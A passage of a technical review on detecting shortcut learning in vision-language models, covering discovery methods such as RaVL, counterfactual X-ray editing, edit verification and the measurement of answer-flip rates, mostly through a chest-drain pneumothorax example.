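Yang and colleagues tried the method on CLIP before any fine-tuning, using ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers was more than 60 points lower when there was no baby in the picture, and it tended to mistake them for water bottles. The accuracy gap was 45 points between can openers with and without a visible can, and 8 points between pencil sharpeners with and without a pencil. They ran the search on the training images because the validation set has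 only 50 images per class, and chance can easily produce a large gap in so small a sample. If an attribute appears in five of the 50 images, one more error among those five moves the gap by 20 points. Searching hundreds of attributes and keeping the largest gaps makes this worse, so it is sensible to confirm each finding on images not used in the search.

Detector errors have the opposite effect. If a detector misses one drain in five, 90 of the 450 pneumothorax X-rays with a drain are wrongly placed in the "no drain" group, which then contains 140 images. The drain rule classifies those 90 correctly, so its accuracy in this group appears to be 64% instead of 0%, and the gap shrinks from 100 points to 36. A list of everyday objects is also a poor starting point for radiology. The analyst would need a list of tubes, leads and markers, and a detector that recognises them.

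### Image regions instead of object names

*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) introduces region-aware vision-language learning, which finds candidate features without needing a list of them in advance. The method needs a set of images with correct class labels. It splits each image into regions, which can be equal quadrants or boxes proposed by another network. The image encoder of the model being examined turns each region into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups regions with similar embeddings. For chest X-rays, one cluster might contain drains, another lung edges and a third printed markers. A person must then look at the clusters to find out what they contain.

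The *cluster influence score* measures how often a cluster appears to be responsible for errors. Take a cluster c and a class y on which the model is less accurate when c is present. Let E be the set of misclassified images of class y that contain a region from c. In each image i, RaVL finds the region r that best matches the wrong class the model chose. The score is the share of images in which this region belongs to R_c, the set of regions in the cluster:

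$$H_c^y = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[r_i^{\max} \in R_c]$$

A cluster's overall score is its highest score for any class, and RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25.

The remaining clusters are ranked by the *cluster performance gap*, a weighted version of the accuracy gap. If p_in and p_out are the accuracies on images of class y with and without the cluster, and n_in and n_out are the numbers of such images, then

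$$G_c^y = w_y\,(p_{in}^y - p_{out}^y), \qquad w_y = \frac{2\min(n_{in}^y, n_{out}^y)}{n_{in}^y + n_{out}^y}$$

The weight is 1 if half the images contain the feature and falls towards 0 if nearly all or nearly none do. This keeps a handful of unusual images from dominating the ranking. The final score is the sum of the absolute gaps over all classes.

For the drain rule, the influence score counts errors on the 25 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. If the drain is the region that best matches "pneumothorax" in all of them, the score is 1. The performance gap is 0.2 for the pneumothorax class, where 50 of 500 images lack a drain, and 0.1 for the other class, where 25 of 500 have one. The two gaps add up to 0.3, but they would add up to 2 on a set in which half of each class had a drain. So a hospital that checks its model on its own typical patients will see a much weaker signal than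 one that collects the rare combinations. If no patient without pneumothorax had a drain, the influence score could not be calculated.

Varma and colleagues interpret a low influence score as a sign that a feature is neutral or belongs to the class itself. This makes sense for their example of a model that associates flowers with butterflies, because a picture of another animal rarely contains a butterfly. Medical signs more often appear in patients without the disease. The lung-edge rule misdiagnoses the 60 patients without pneumothorax whose lung edge looks collapsed, and the lung edge causes all of those errors. RaVL would therefore rank the causal feature as the most likely spurious feature, and an expert would have to reject it.

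### Tests with planted shortcuts

Testing a discovery method requires models whose spurious correlations are already known. To create them, Varma and colleagues built 620 fine-tuning datasets in which a chosen visual feature accompanied a chosen label, such as a red rectangle with the digit nine or people with couches. They fine-tuned CLIP models on these datasets with three random seeds each, and kept only the settings in which the model had learned the planted correlation. In every run, accuracy on the associated label had to be more than 10 points lower without the feature, and accuracy on some other label had to be more than 10 points lower with it. This left 654 settings.

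They measured success by Precision@10, the percentage of the ten most typical regions in the top-ranked cluster that contain the planted feature. They compared RaVL with the accuracy-gap method of Yang and colleagues, with a random ordering, and with three methods originally designed to find groups of misclassified images.

| Method | All 654 settings | 168 settings with the strongest shortcuts |
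|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy gap | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| George | 19.3 | 7.7 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 9.0 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 12.5 |

Across all settings, only RaVL did better than chance. Much of its advantage seems to come from the weighting. In 171 settings with ordinary photographs, the unweighted gap reached 21.2, the weighted gap 40.9, and the weighted gap combined with the influence score 46.0.

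The test was easier than a real search in several ways. RaVL and the methods it was compared with received the true region boxes, which for the photographs came from human annotation. The results therefore show how well RaVL ranks regions, but not whether it can find the right ones. A chest drain is thin and can run through several quadrants of an image, so a cruder division might never isolate it. The evaluation images were also chosen so that the feature and the label did not correlate, which is the best condition for the weighted gap. Finally, the test included only settings where the shortcut produced a large accuracy gap, so it provides little evidence about shortcuts with smaller effects.

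Varma and colleagues then applied RaVL to 12 off-the-shelf models with no deliberately planted shortcuts. One CLIP model was 48 points more accurate on fast food restaurants when a shop sign was visible. On chest X-rays, they examined two versions of PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on radiology images and captions from medical publications. One was 15.3 points more accurate on cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible.

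The cardiomegaly result is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut. This version of PubMedCLIP was right about only 14.0% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly. The reported accuracies imply roughly 110 such X-rays among the 489 images, so the gap is based on about 15 correct answers. The labels came from another X-ray classifier rather than from radiologists, and that classifier might also respond to clips. Patients who kept their clothes on for the X-ray may also have differed from those who undressed.

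All 12 models had a performance gap above zero, and Varma and colleagues take this as evidence that all of them had learned spurious correlations. However, the gap is a sum of absolute values, so chance alone would make it positive. A fairer test would be to shuffle the record of which images contain the feature and recompute the gap, many times over, to see how large it gets by chance.

### Searching without class labels

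Labelled images are scarce in many domains. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, use a ranking instead. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects, attributes and settings from the captions. The VLM then ranks the images by how well they match a query. For each extracted item e, the method compares its frequency among the top-ranked images with its frequency overall:

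$$\Delta(e) = p_{top}(e) - p_{all}(e)$$

If the captioner mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the expected difference in mention rates between the two sets of images is (α − β) times the true difference in how often the item appears. Caption errors therefore shrink the expected difference but do not reverse it as long as α is larger than β. The proof assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rate in both sets.

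In one test, searching a collection of faces for "good" returned a disproportionate number of smiling ones. Parent and colleagues also searched for "person" and checked the shifts they found on a second collection of faces, where 14 of 15 were in the same direction.

When the search term is a disease, the result depends heavily on which images are ranked. Suppose all 1,000 X-rays in the example are ranked for "pneumothorax" by a model that uses only the lung edge. The 500 X-rays with a collapsed-looking edge rank highest, and 80% of them show a drain, compared with 47.5% overall. The method would report a shift of 32 points for a feature the model doesn't use, because drains are common in patients with the disease. Ranking only the patients with pneumothorax solves the problem, since 90% have a drain both at the top of the ranking and overall, but it requires the labels that the method was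 meant to do without.

Another approach searches the model's internal features instead of its outputs. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how the concepts inside an image classifier influence one another, then identifies concepts that the classifier relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. The search needs no human annotation, but a person must still decide which data counts as unbiased.

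### Traces of the camera and the file format

Some shortcuts have no name, image region or caption to identify them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that how close together image encoders place two pictures depends on the camera and image processing as well as the content. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace this to correlations in the training data in *Invisible Shortcuts*. For example, in a large web collection of images and captions, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

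They tested the explanation by creating such correlations themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied the share of images that followed their class's setting. To measure how much a model relied on compression, they classified test images by their nearest neighbours under two conditions. In one, the images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, the images of the wrong classes did. A model that ignores compression would be equally accurate in both. The difference in accuracy grew with the strength of the correlation in training. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images compressed according to the training scheme.

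Stojnić and colleagues found a similar pattern for camera settings when they trained models with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million images and captions. They trained from scratch on photographs, so their results don't show how much a medical VLM picks up during fine-tuning. But the results make the hospital marker more worrying, because cropping the word "PORTABLE" out of an X-ray wouldn't remove whatever traces the portable machine left in the rest of the image.

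RaVL would not find such traces because, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, it looks for local features and can miss global ones such as brightness. An analyst can still compute an accuracy gap for an attribute in the file's records, such as the machine, compression or hospital. The list of attributes can be useful even if it is incomplete. In the compression experiment, the models also became better at encoding resizing and camera make, which suggests that they had learned to use fine pixel-level detail in general. Stojnić and colleagues greatly reduced the sensitivity by adding random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion during training. X-rays are already grey, so greyscale conversion would not change them.

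### Shortcuts in the question

A visual question answering model can also learn a shortcut from the text. According to *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases* (2025), imbalanced data lead models to associate types of question with categories of answer and neglect the image. For example, a model asked which disease is visible in the right lung may answer "pneumonia" whatever the X-ray shows (*RadImageNet-VQA*, 2025). Listing the most common answers to each type of question in the fine-tuning data is an easy way to find candidate shortcuts.

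*MedQA-MM* (2026) lists other giveaways, including answers that appear in the question, patient demographics that point to a stereotyped diagnosis, and any mention of an earlier diagnosis or treatment. A question that mentions a recently inserted chest drain gives away a pneumothorax, just as the tube in the image does. The paper recommends removing such details unless the task is to assess a patient after treatment.

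The most direct evidence about fine-tuned models comes from *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked questions about images from gallbladder operations in two versions with the same correct answer. One version named the instrument, such as the bipolar forceps. The other identified it by a box, an arrow, its position or a description such as "the tool in the surgeon's right hand". Five models fine-tuned on the first version lost between 3.7 and 8.0 points of accuracy on the second. Four of them were also tested without this fine-tuning, and their changes ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.2.

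Accuracy fell most on questions about what an instrument was doing and to which tissue. In one model, accuracy on actions fell from 79.4% to 29.7% when Shin and colleagues removed the instrument names, but only to 72.6% when they kept the names and removed the image. That model evidently got most of its answers about actions from the instrument's name.

The overall losses are harder to interpret because the models had never seen the new phrasing during fine-tuning and, without the name, also had to identify the instrument. Boxes and arrows, which locate the instrument most precisely, led to larger losses than descriptions in words. This could mean that the models are bad at using visual evidence, as Shin and colleagues conclude, or that the markings were unfamiliar. Including both phrasings in the fine-tuning data would help separate these explanations.

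An older approach is to make the usual answers to a type of question differ between the training and test data. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes VQA-CP, a 2018 benchmark that does this. A model that has memorised the usual answers from the training data does badly on the test, even if nobody can say which words it relied on.

### Harder cases and hidden shortcuts

Like the AUROC gaps in the background section, an accuracy gap may only reflect easier cases. Suppose a model uses only the lung edge and detects 95% of large collapses but 60% of small ones. If 80% of pneumothorax patients with a drain have a large collapse, compared with 20% of those without, the model will detect 88% of the cases with a drain and 67% of those without. The model ignores drains, but its gap is 21 points, larger than the one for clothing clips.

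Comparing only collapses of the same size would eliminate this gap, but size may not be the only difference. Patients with drains are also more likely to be in intensive care, to lie flat during the X-ray and to have other tubes in the picture. RaVL's influence score has the same problem because it also relies on images as they happen to occur, so a region can match the wrong label best without being the reason for the model's mistake.

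The same kind of difference can hide a shortcut. If blur in images from portable machines lowers a model's accuracy on pneumothorax by 10 points, and the printed marker raises it by 10 points by pushing the model towards the right diagnosis, the gap is zero. A cue that raises every score slightly may also leave no gap, because few scores cross the threshold for a diagnosis. So an expert who suspects a feature for medical reasons should keep it on the list even if it shows no gap.

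These searches produce a list of possible spurious correlations, each of which needs to be tested with an intervention. The size of the gap, the number of images behind it and the likely differences between the groups help to decide which to test first. Some interventions are simple, such as rewording a question or saving an image with different compression. Erasing a chest drain from an image is harder, because the editor has to fill in the lung behind it without changing the evidence of a collapse.

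## Making counterfactual images and checking the edits

Interventions on a model's input range from crude ones, which are easy to carry out but change many features at once, to fine ones, which isolate a feature but are harder to make and to trust.

| Intervention | What stays fixed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold or blank the image | The question | Does the answer depend on the image at all? |
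| Shuffle pieces of the image | The question, fine texture and overall brightness | Does the arrangement of the parts matter? |
| Swap in a similar image with a different answer | The question and whatever the images share | Can the model tell the two cases apart? |
| Cut and paste a region | Every pixel outside the region | Does the content of this region matter? |
| Edit with a generative model | Whatever the generator preserves | Does this feature matter when it looks realistic? |
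| Edit the text | The image | Does this wording matter? |

Withholding the image is a sensible first test because some models answer almost as well without it. The surgical model, for example, kept most of its accuracy on questions about actions. But blanking an X-ray removes both the drain and the lung edge, so a model that relies on the drain would still pass. A black rectangle is also unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the answer. Showing the model another patient's X-ray avoids this problem.

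A swap is more informative if both images contain the suspected shortcut. For example, two patients might both have drains, but one's lung is still collapsed and the other's has re-expanded. A model following the drain rule would give both the same diagnosis and be wrong about one. However, the X-rays also differ in exposure and in the patients' build and posture, any of which might explain a change in a model's answer. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, consider it infeasible to collect pairs of existing photographs that differ in only one way, because even photographs that fit the same caption vary so much.

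Cutting and pasting can produce such pairs. Waterbirds, one of the datasets that Le and colleagues review, was made by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on land or water backgrounds. This is harder with a drain because an X-ray is a projection through the whole chest. A pasted strip brings the other patient's ribs and lung tissue along with the tube, and its border may leave a seam. Erasing a drain leaves a gap that has to be filled.

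Text is the easiest input to edit precisely. FOIL-COCO, another dataset in their review, changes one word of a caption so that it no longer fits the photograph. In a question about an X-ray, an analyst could delete the words "after drain insertion" and leave the image unchanged. This tests whether the model uses the wording as a shortcut, but not whether it uses the tube in the picture as one.

### How a generative edit works

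Many current image generators are diffusion models. During training, such a model receives images mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise, usually with the help of a description of the image. If x₀ is the image and ε the noise, the mixture at step t is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where ᾱₜ falls towards zero as t increases, so that the last mixture is almost pure noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step.

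Editing an existing image x takes three steps. The analyst describes the change, for example by rewriting a caption or by setting a "drain" variable from present to absent. The generator G then runs in reverse under the original description c, which gives the latent code u from which it would produce this particular image. Finally, it runs forwards from the same code under the new description c′:

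$$u = G^{-1}(x, c), \qquad \tilde{x} = G(u, c')$$

Finding the code is the abduction step from the background section, so ideally the code carries everything that the description leaves open.

The reverse run, or inversion, can lose information. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. A deterministic inversion finds a single noise image but smooths away fine detail, which could include a thin lung edge. An "edit-friendly" inversion also stores the noise needed at every step, so regenerating under the original description returns the original image exactly. With either version, regenerating under a new description may still change things the description doesn't mention.

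### An automatic pipeline for photographs

Le and colleagues built an early pipeline that produces pairs of images and captions without human editors. It starts from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A language model generates ten replacements for each noun, for example changing "a remote in his hand" to "a toy in his hand". The pipeline keeps replacements that are nouns and that leave the sentence similar, but not too similar, to the original. It then picks the most natural-sounding caption.

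Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, next produces an image for each of the two captions. If it generated them independently, the child might have a different face and be in a different room in each. Prompt-to-Prompt prevents much of this by reusing the attention maps, which link words to regions of the image, from one generation in the other. The right amount of reuse varies with the edit, so the pipeline generates 100 pairs at random settings. It uses CLIP to discard images that fit their captions badly, then selects the pair in which the change between the images best matches the change between the captions. Both images are synthetic, so the pipeline doesn't need to invert a real photograph.

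The result was 17,410 pairs. Human annotators saw each image with both captions and chose the one that fitted better. They picked the intended caption for 79% of the images made from original captions and 67% of those made from altered captions. A test that compares the two images in a pair needs both to match their intended captions, and these rates imply that between 46% and 67% of the pairs did.

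The errors mattered little when Le and colleagues used the images as training data. They fine-tuned CLIP on 13,928 examples and tested how well it matched images to captions from another collection. The average score rose from 84.1 to 89.1, whether all the examples were real or half were counterfactual. On six image recognition datasets, the half-counterfactual mixture did slightly better, with 79.5% accuracy against 78.9%. Leaving out the examples that annotators had matched incorrectly made almost no difference. The same errors would be much more harmful in a test, because a correct answer about what a faulty image shows would be marked wrong.

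### Generating chest X-rays

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, deal with the shortage of labelled medical images by training a generator on one large collection and then adapting it to another, a step they call specialisation. Instead of a text prompt, their generator, RadCF, takes values for the patient's age and sex, the view (whether the beam entered the chest from the front or the back), and whether there is an effusion (fluid around the lung). A flow-matching network, which learns a continuous path between images and noise, runs one way to find the latent code and the other way to produce the edited X-ray. It works on a compressed version of the image, so any detail lost in compression can't be recovered.

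Specialising the generator trains 24 million low-rank parameters in the flow network, plus the 84 million parameters of the network that compresses the images. Training the flow network from scratch would mean training 766 million. With 5% of the images in the NIH-14 collection, the specialised generator produced the requested view in 99.3% of edits, compared with 68.4% for one trained from scratch on the same images. This is encouraging for hospitals with little data of their own.

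Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check whether each edit had the requested effect and left the other variables unchanged. They also changed each variable and then changed it back, and used LPIPS to measure how far the result was from the original. LPIPS is a score of perceived difference that is zero for identical images. The table below shows how four types of generator performed on edits that added or removed an effusion. The last column compares the edited images as a group with real ones, and lower values mean greater realism.

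| Generator | Requested effusion state | Sex unchanged | Round-trip difference | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Flow on full images | 49.7% | 97.7% | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.039 | 0.83 |

The autoencoder almost always produced the requested effusion state, but it changed the apparent sex of nearly a quarter of the patients. RadCF made the most realistic images, but about a third of its effusion edits failed according to the classifier. In a separate comparison, SDXL, a general text-driven generator, produced the requested effusion state in 77.6% of edits but preserved the apparent sex in only 68%.

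The result closest to erasing a drain comes from BRAX, a collection that also records whether a medical device is visible. RadCF learned to add and remove devices in BRAX images, and the classifier confirmed the requested state in 72.9% of edits. Failed erasures make a shortcut look weaker than it is. If 27% of attempts left the drain in place and had no other effect, the average drop in the example would be 41 points instead of 56.

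Xing and colleagues then used view edits to look for a shortcut. They trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which view and effusion correlated to different degrees. Changing the view altered 11% of predictions when there was no correlation and 47% when it was strongest. The classifiers' AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing largely missed the difference that the edits revealed. The 11% may partly reflect accidental changes to the effusion. In the comparison of generators, the classifier could still identify the original effusion state in 72.6% of RadCF's view edits, compared with 80.7% of its sex edits and 82.7% of its age edits.

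### What a sound edit must change

Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, derive what an edit should do from the causal graph. Let i be the original image, i′ the edited one, and X the feature that the edit sets to x′. The other features are either descendants of X (De), which X affects directly or indirectly, or non-descendants (ND), which it does not affect. If F(i) stands for all the features of the original image, the probability that i′ is the right counterfactual is

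$$P(i'_{x'}\mid i) = \mathbb{1}[X(i')=x'] \cdot \mathbb{1}[ND(i')=ND(i)] \cdot P(De_{x'}=De(i')\mid F(i))$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. So the target must change, everything it doesn't affect must stay the same, and its consequences must follow with the right probability. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a woman in a sunny garden so that it is raining. Her age and pose should stay the same, but an umbrella should probably appear. An editing method that preserves as much as possible would not add one.

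Using an edit as a test adds a fourth condition, which is that somebody must know the correct answer for the edited image.

As with invariance to drains, whether the lung should change when someone erases a drain that was treating it depends on whether the edit concerns the visible tube or the decision to insert it. Erasing only the tube should leave the lung exactly as it is, but undoing the decision may require the lung to collapse again.

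Confusing the two edits can hide a shortcut. For example, the combined model from the background section gives a score of 71.1% to an X-ray of a patient whose lung has re-expanded around a working drain. Erasing only the drain lowers the score to 1.4%, a drop of 70 points. Undoing the treatment removes the drain but also brings back the collapsed lung edge, which lowers the score to 43.6%, a drop of only 27 points. The lung edge raises the score and partly offsets the effect of removing the drain, so the second edit makes the model's reliance on the drain look less than half as strong.

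The hospital may have recorded "pneumothorax" for this patient because they were being treated for it, but with the tube erased, nothing in the image supports that label. A radiologist should therefore label the edited X-ray from what it shows instead of copying the recorded label.

There can be good reasons for an edit to include the consequences of a change. Patients with severe effusions are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down, which changes the view. Xing and colleagues made effusion edits with the view fixed, which tests the response to fluid alone, and with the view allowed to change with the effusion, which shows what a typical patient with an effusion would look like. The classifier's output matched the requested effusion state in 82.7% of cases for both kinds of edit, but the edits that also changed the view were harder to reverse and less realistic.

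*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) uses a VLM to list the concepts in an image, propose causal arrows between them and predict which other concepts a change would affect. A diffusion model then edits the corresponding regions. This could produce a first draft of the graph faster than working by hand, but the VLM may have learned the same false associations that the test is meant to find, so a domain expert would still need to check the arrows.

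### What images and labels cannot determine

Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels alone almost never determine what an edited image should look like, which follows from the causal hierarchy theorem. They also prove that adding the correct causal graph still does not determine the edited image's appearance.

Their example is a collection of portraits in which 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. The graph has an arrow from age to hair colour. The probability that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were older depends on how greyness in youth is related to greyness in old age. Of 100 young people, 20 have grey hair now and 40 will have it when they are old. If all 20 stay grey, the other 20 must come from the 80 who aren't grey now, so the probability is 25%. If greyness in youth is unrelated to greyness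 in old age, it is 40%. If, implausibly, all 20 lost their grey hair, 40 of the other 80 would have to turn grey, so it would be 50%.

All three possibilities fit the same portraits and graph, because the data show how common grey hair is at each age but never show one person at two ages with everything else equal. Without the graph, even 0% would be possible, because a common cause could produce the correlation between age and hair colour.

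The data also may not show how an edit should affect features that nobody has labelled. Suppose that, at every age, half the people in the portraits are smiling. Ageing might leave each person's expression unchanged, or it might turn every smile into a neutral face and vice versa. Both would produce the same collection of portraits, so the data can't rule out the second possibility, although common sense does.

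Pan and Bareinboim therefore offer a weaker guarantee that covers only a "care set", the labelled features that the user chooses as important for the task. If a generator reproduces the observed images and labels, and its structure respects the graph, its counterfactual probabilities for these features will fall within the range that the data and graph allow. In the portrait example, an edit that makes someone older must leave the person's sex unchanged, and non-grey hair must turn grey between 25% and 50% of the time.

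They tested a generator of this kind on coloured handwritten digits, some with a blue bar at the top of the image. Larger digits were more often red, although the digit did not affect the colour, and larger digits made the bar less likely. Turning a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. The new generator stayed within this range in all four runs, but the three methods they compared it with did not. One of those methods tended to change the colour as well, because it followed the correlation in the data.

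A drain eraser could make the same kind of mistake. If a generator has learned from a hospital where drains accompany collapsed lungs, it may also close the gap at the lung edge when asked for "no drain". The combined model's score would then fall from 99.2% to 1.4%, and an analyst who missed the lung change would attribute 98 points to the drain instead of 56.

The theory specifies the result of erasing a tube more precisely than the result of undoing a treatment. The visible tube affects no other feature in the graph, so every other labelled feature must stay the same, with no range of probabilities to consider. Adding or removing a collapse is less certain, since the data don't determine how large this patient's collapse would be. Even for the tube, the guarantee covers only the labelled properties of the lung. If the labels record whether there is a collapse but not its size, a generator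 can shrink the collapse while erasing the tube and still meet the requirement.

### Edits that work through meaningless patterns

Some edits flip a classifier's answer without changing anything a person would notice. These adversarial patterns are a particular danger when a program searches for any edit that changes the answer, as many methods for explaining classifiers do. These methods follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the classifier's score. According to Bender and colleagues, they often produce adversarial noise instead of a meaningful change.

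Their alternative, the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE), edits the embedding of a frozen encoder such as CLIP. A dictionary supplies directions v_k in the embedding space, each of which ideally represents one concept. An edit adds a multiple of one direction,

$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

and a diffusion model turns the new embedding into an image. The concept's value may not go beyond the range seen in real images, which limits the size of the step.

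DiDAE can also rank the concepts that a classifier uses. A linear approximation of the classifier first predicts which edits would flip the answer. The diffusion model then generates the edited images, and the real classifier labels them. A flip counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its answer and an embedding of the new image shows that the intended concept moved in the right direction.

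This made a large difference in a test with fireboats and lifeboats, where Bender and colleagues had planted water jets as a shortcut. The linear copy predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, and 92 of them passed verification. Another direction, which an automatic naming tool called "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips but only 4 verified ones. An analyst who relied on the predictions would have ranked it the second most important concept.

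However, verifying an edit doesn't establish what it changes in the image. In a test with railway cars, one direction seemed to concern tracks, but edits along it often removed the car and left an empty railway line. These edits moved the intended component and changed the classifier's prediction, but the images didn't isolate the effect of tracks.

Bender and colleagues argue that an edit may be meaningless even if it also flips a second, independently trained classifier, because some adversarial patterns work on many models. On portraits, the strongest gradient-based method flipped hair-colour classifiers more often than DiDAE did, and its flips transferred better to other models, but it often added masks and odd textures to the faces. Bender and colleagues put more weight on whether training on the edited images improves accuracy on real ones, since a classifier should learn nothing useful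 from a meaningless pattern. They also call for a blinded human study of the images.

The danger is smaller when an analyst decides to erase a drain without consulting the model being tested, because the process doesn't search for edits that flip the model's prediction. But the generator can still leave traces in the image, and image encoders can be sensitive to traces as slight as those left by file compression.

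### Checking the edits

A radiologist can judge most of what matters in an edited X-ray, but will miss patterns too faint to see. Ideally, the radiologist reads a mix of edited and untouched images without knowing which is which, and records whether each shows a drain, whether the lung has collapsed, and by how much. These readings serve as the correct labels and show where an edit failed to remove the drain or accidentally changed the lung.

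An independent classifier can check far more images, but it must not rely on the same shortcut. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains would label an X-ray as healthy once the drain was erased, even if the lung was still collapsed. The analyst should first test the classifier on real X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains and of healthy lungs with them. The classifier should also not have been used to make the edits. Le and colleagues left CLIP out of their main retrieval comparison because they had used it to help select the images.

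For a local edit, the analyst can measure how much the image changed outside the drain region. Copying the original pixels back outside that region brings the difference to zero, though it may leave a seam at the border. This doesn't work for age or view, which affect the whole image. An average over the whole image can also be misleading, because a lung edge occupies so few pixels that it could disappear with little effect on the average. It is better to measure the area around the lung edge separately.

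Placebo edits show how much the editing process itself affects the model. The simplest kind inverts an image and regenerates it with the description unchanged. Xing and colleagues used this test to measure image quality. When they adapted the flow network to a new collection but not the network that compresses the images, the regenerated images differed from the originals by an average LPIPS of 0.092, with large changes around the lungs. Adapting both networks reduced the difference to 0.015. With only the flow network adapted, any edit, even one aimed at a device, could have altered the evidence of a collapsed lung.

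This kind of placebo is useless with the edit-friendly inversion, which returns the original exactly unless the description changes. A more demanding placebo replaces the drain with another of the same size in the same place. If that moves the model's score by 20 points, much of a 56-point drop after erasing the drain could be due to editing. Erasing a drain also requires the generator to invent lung tissue, so the analyst needs a second placebo, in which the generator repaints a tube-shaped strip of lung on X-rays without a drain. Neither the radiologist's reading nor the model's score should change.

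## Measuring how the model responds to edited inputs

Once the edited X-rays pass these checks, the analyst runs the model on every version and compares the outputs. The average effect of the drain, as in the background section, is the mean difference in the probability of "pneumothorax" between the versions with and without it. The answer-flip rate is the share of X-rays where the model's final answer differs between the two versions.

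A matching model outputs this probability directly. For an answering model, the analyst can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. If the provider doesn't disclose those probabilities, the analyst can ask the question many times and count the "yes" and "no" replies.

The average effect and the flip rate each miss some changes. If a drain raises the probability of a diagnosis by 0.3 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.3 for the others, the average effect is zero even though many answers may flip. The flip rate counts only changes that cross the cut-off for a diagnosis.

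### Two models and four versions of an X-ray

Suppose an editor makes all four combinations of lung edge and drain for one patient, and two models give these probabilities of pneumothorax:

| Version of the X-ray | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung edge, drain | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Collapsed lung edge, no drain | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Normal lung edge, drain | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Normal lung edge, no drain | 0.05 | 0.06 |
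| **Average effect of the drain** | 0.575 | 0.04 |
| **Average effect of the lung edge** | 0.325 | 0.82 |

A drain raises model A's probability by 0.50 when the lung edge looks collapsed and by 0.65 when it looks normal, an average of 0.575. A collapsed lung edge raises it by 0.25 with a drain and by 0.40 without one, an average of 0.325. Model A therefore relies mainly on the drain, while model B relies almost entirely on the lung edge.

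With a cut-off of 0.5, every drain edit flips model A's answer and no lung-edge edit does. The reverse is true for model B. Model A's apparent complete insensitivity to the lung edge depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, half of the drain edits and half of the lung-edge edits flip its answer, although its probabilities have not changed. An analyst should therefore report average effects as well as flip rates, and calculate the flip rates at the cut-off that doctors will use.

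### Correcting for the effect of editing

Suppose a placebo edit, which redraws the drain without changing it, shifts the probability by 0.03. That is small compared with model A's drain effect of 0.575. But model B's drain effect is only 0.04, so most of it could come from the editing itself.

The right correction depends on whether the edit adds or erases the drain. If editing of any kind raises the score by 0.03, adding a drain overstates its effect by 0.03, and erasing one understates it by the same amount. Model B's true drain effect would then be 0.01 if the analyst had only added drains and 0.07 if the analyst had only erased them. It is better to compare the erased version with a placebo version of the same X-ray than with the original. Both versions then contain traces of the editor, and if those traces are similar, the difference between the scores is mostly due to the drain.

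If the editing shifts some scores up and others down, the shifts may cancel in the average effect, but they still add flips. For a yes-or-no answer, let f be the share of answers that the drain alone would flip and q the share that a placebo flips. If the two are independent, the observed flip rate is

$$F = f + q - 2fq$$

because an answer that flips twice returns to where it started. With an observed rate of 14% and a placebo rate of 10%, the drain accounts for a flip rate of only 5%.

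Vision-language models change some of their answers even when nothing relevant in the input has changed. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports two runs of the same medical VLM with identical inputs and settings. The verdict changed on 3 of 60 items (5%) with the real image and 5 of 60 (8%) with a blank one. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) gives flip rates for changes that should not affect a diagnosis from an MRI scan. Across three models and two types of scan, rewording the question flipped 9% to 15% of answers, and showing the images in reverse order flipped 10% to 28%. A flip rate of 12% after erasing a drain from an image would therefore mean little without the same model's placebo rate, which is how often its answers flip when nothing relevant has changed.

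The flip rate also depends on how the analyst counts flips. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, three of the five disagreements with blank images were between an answer and a refusal to answer. A count of changes between "yes" and "no" would leave these out. If a test rewords each question five times and counts a flip when any rewording changes the answer, a 5% chance of a flip per rewording becomes a 23% flip rate per question, assuming the flips are independent.

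### Why invariance needs a test of sensitivity

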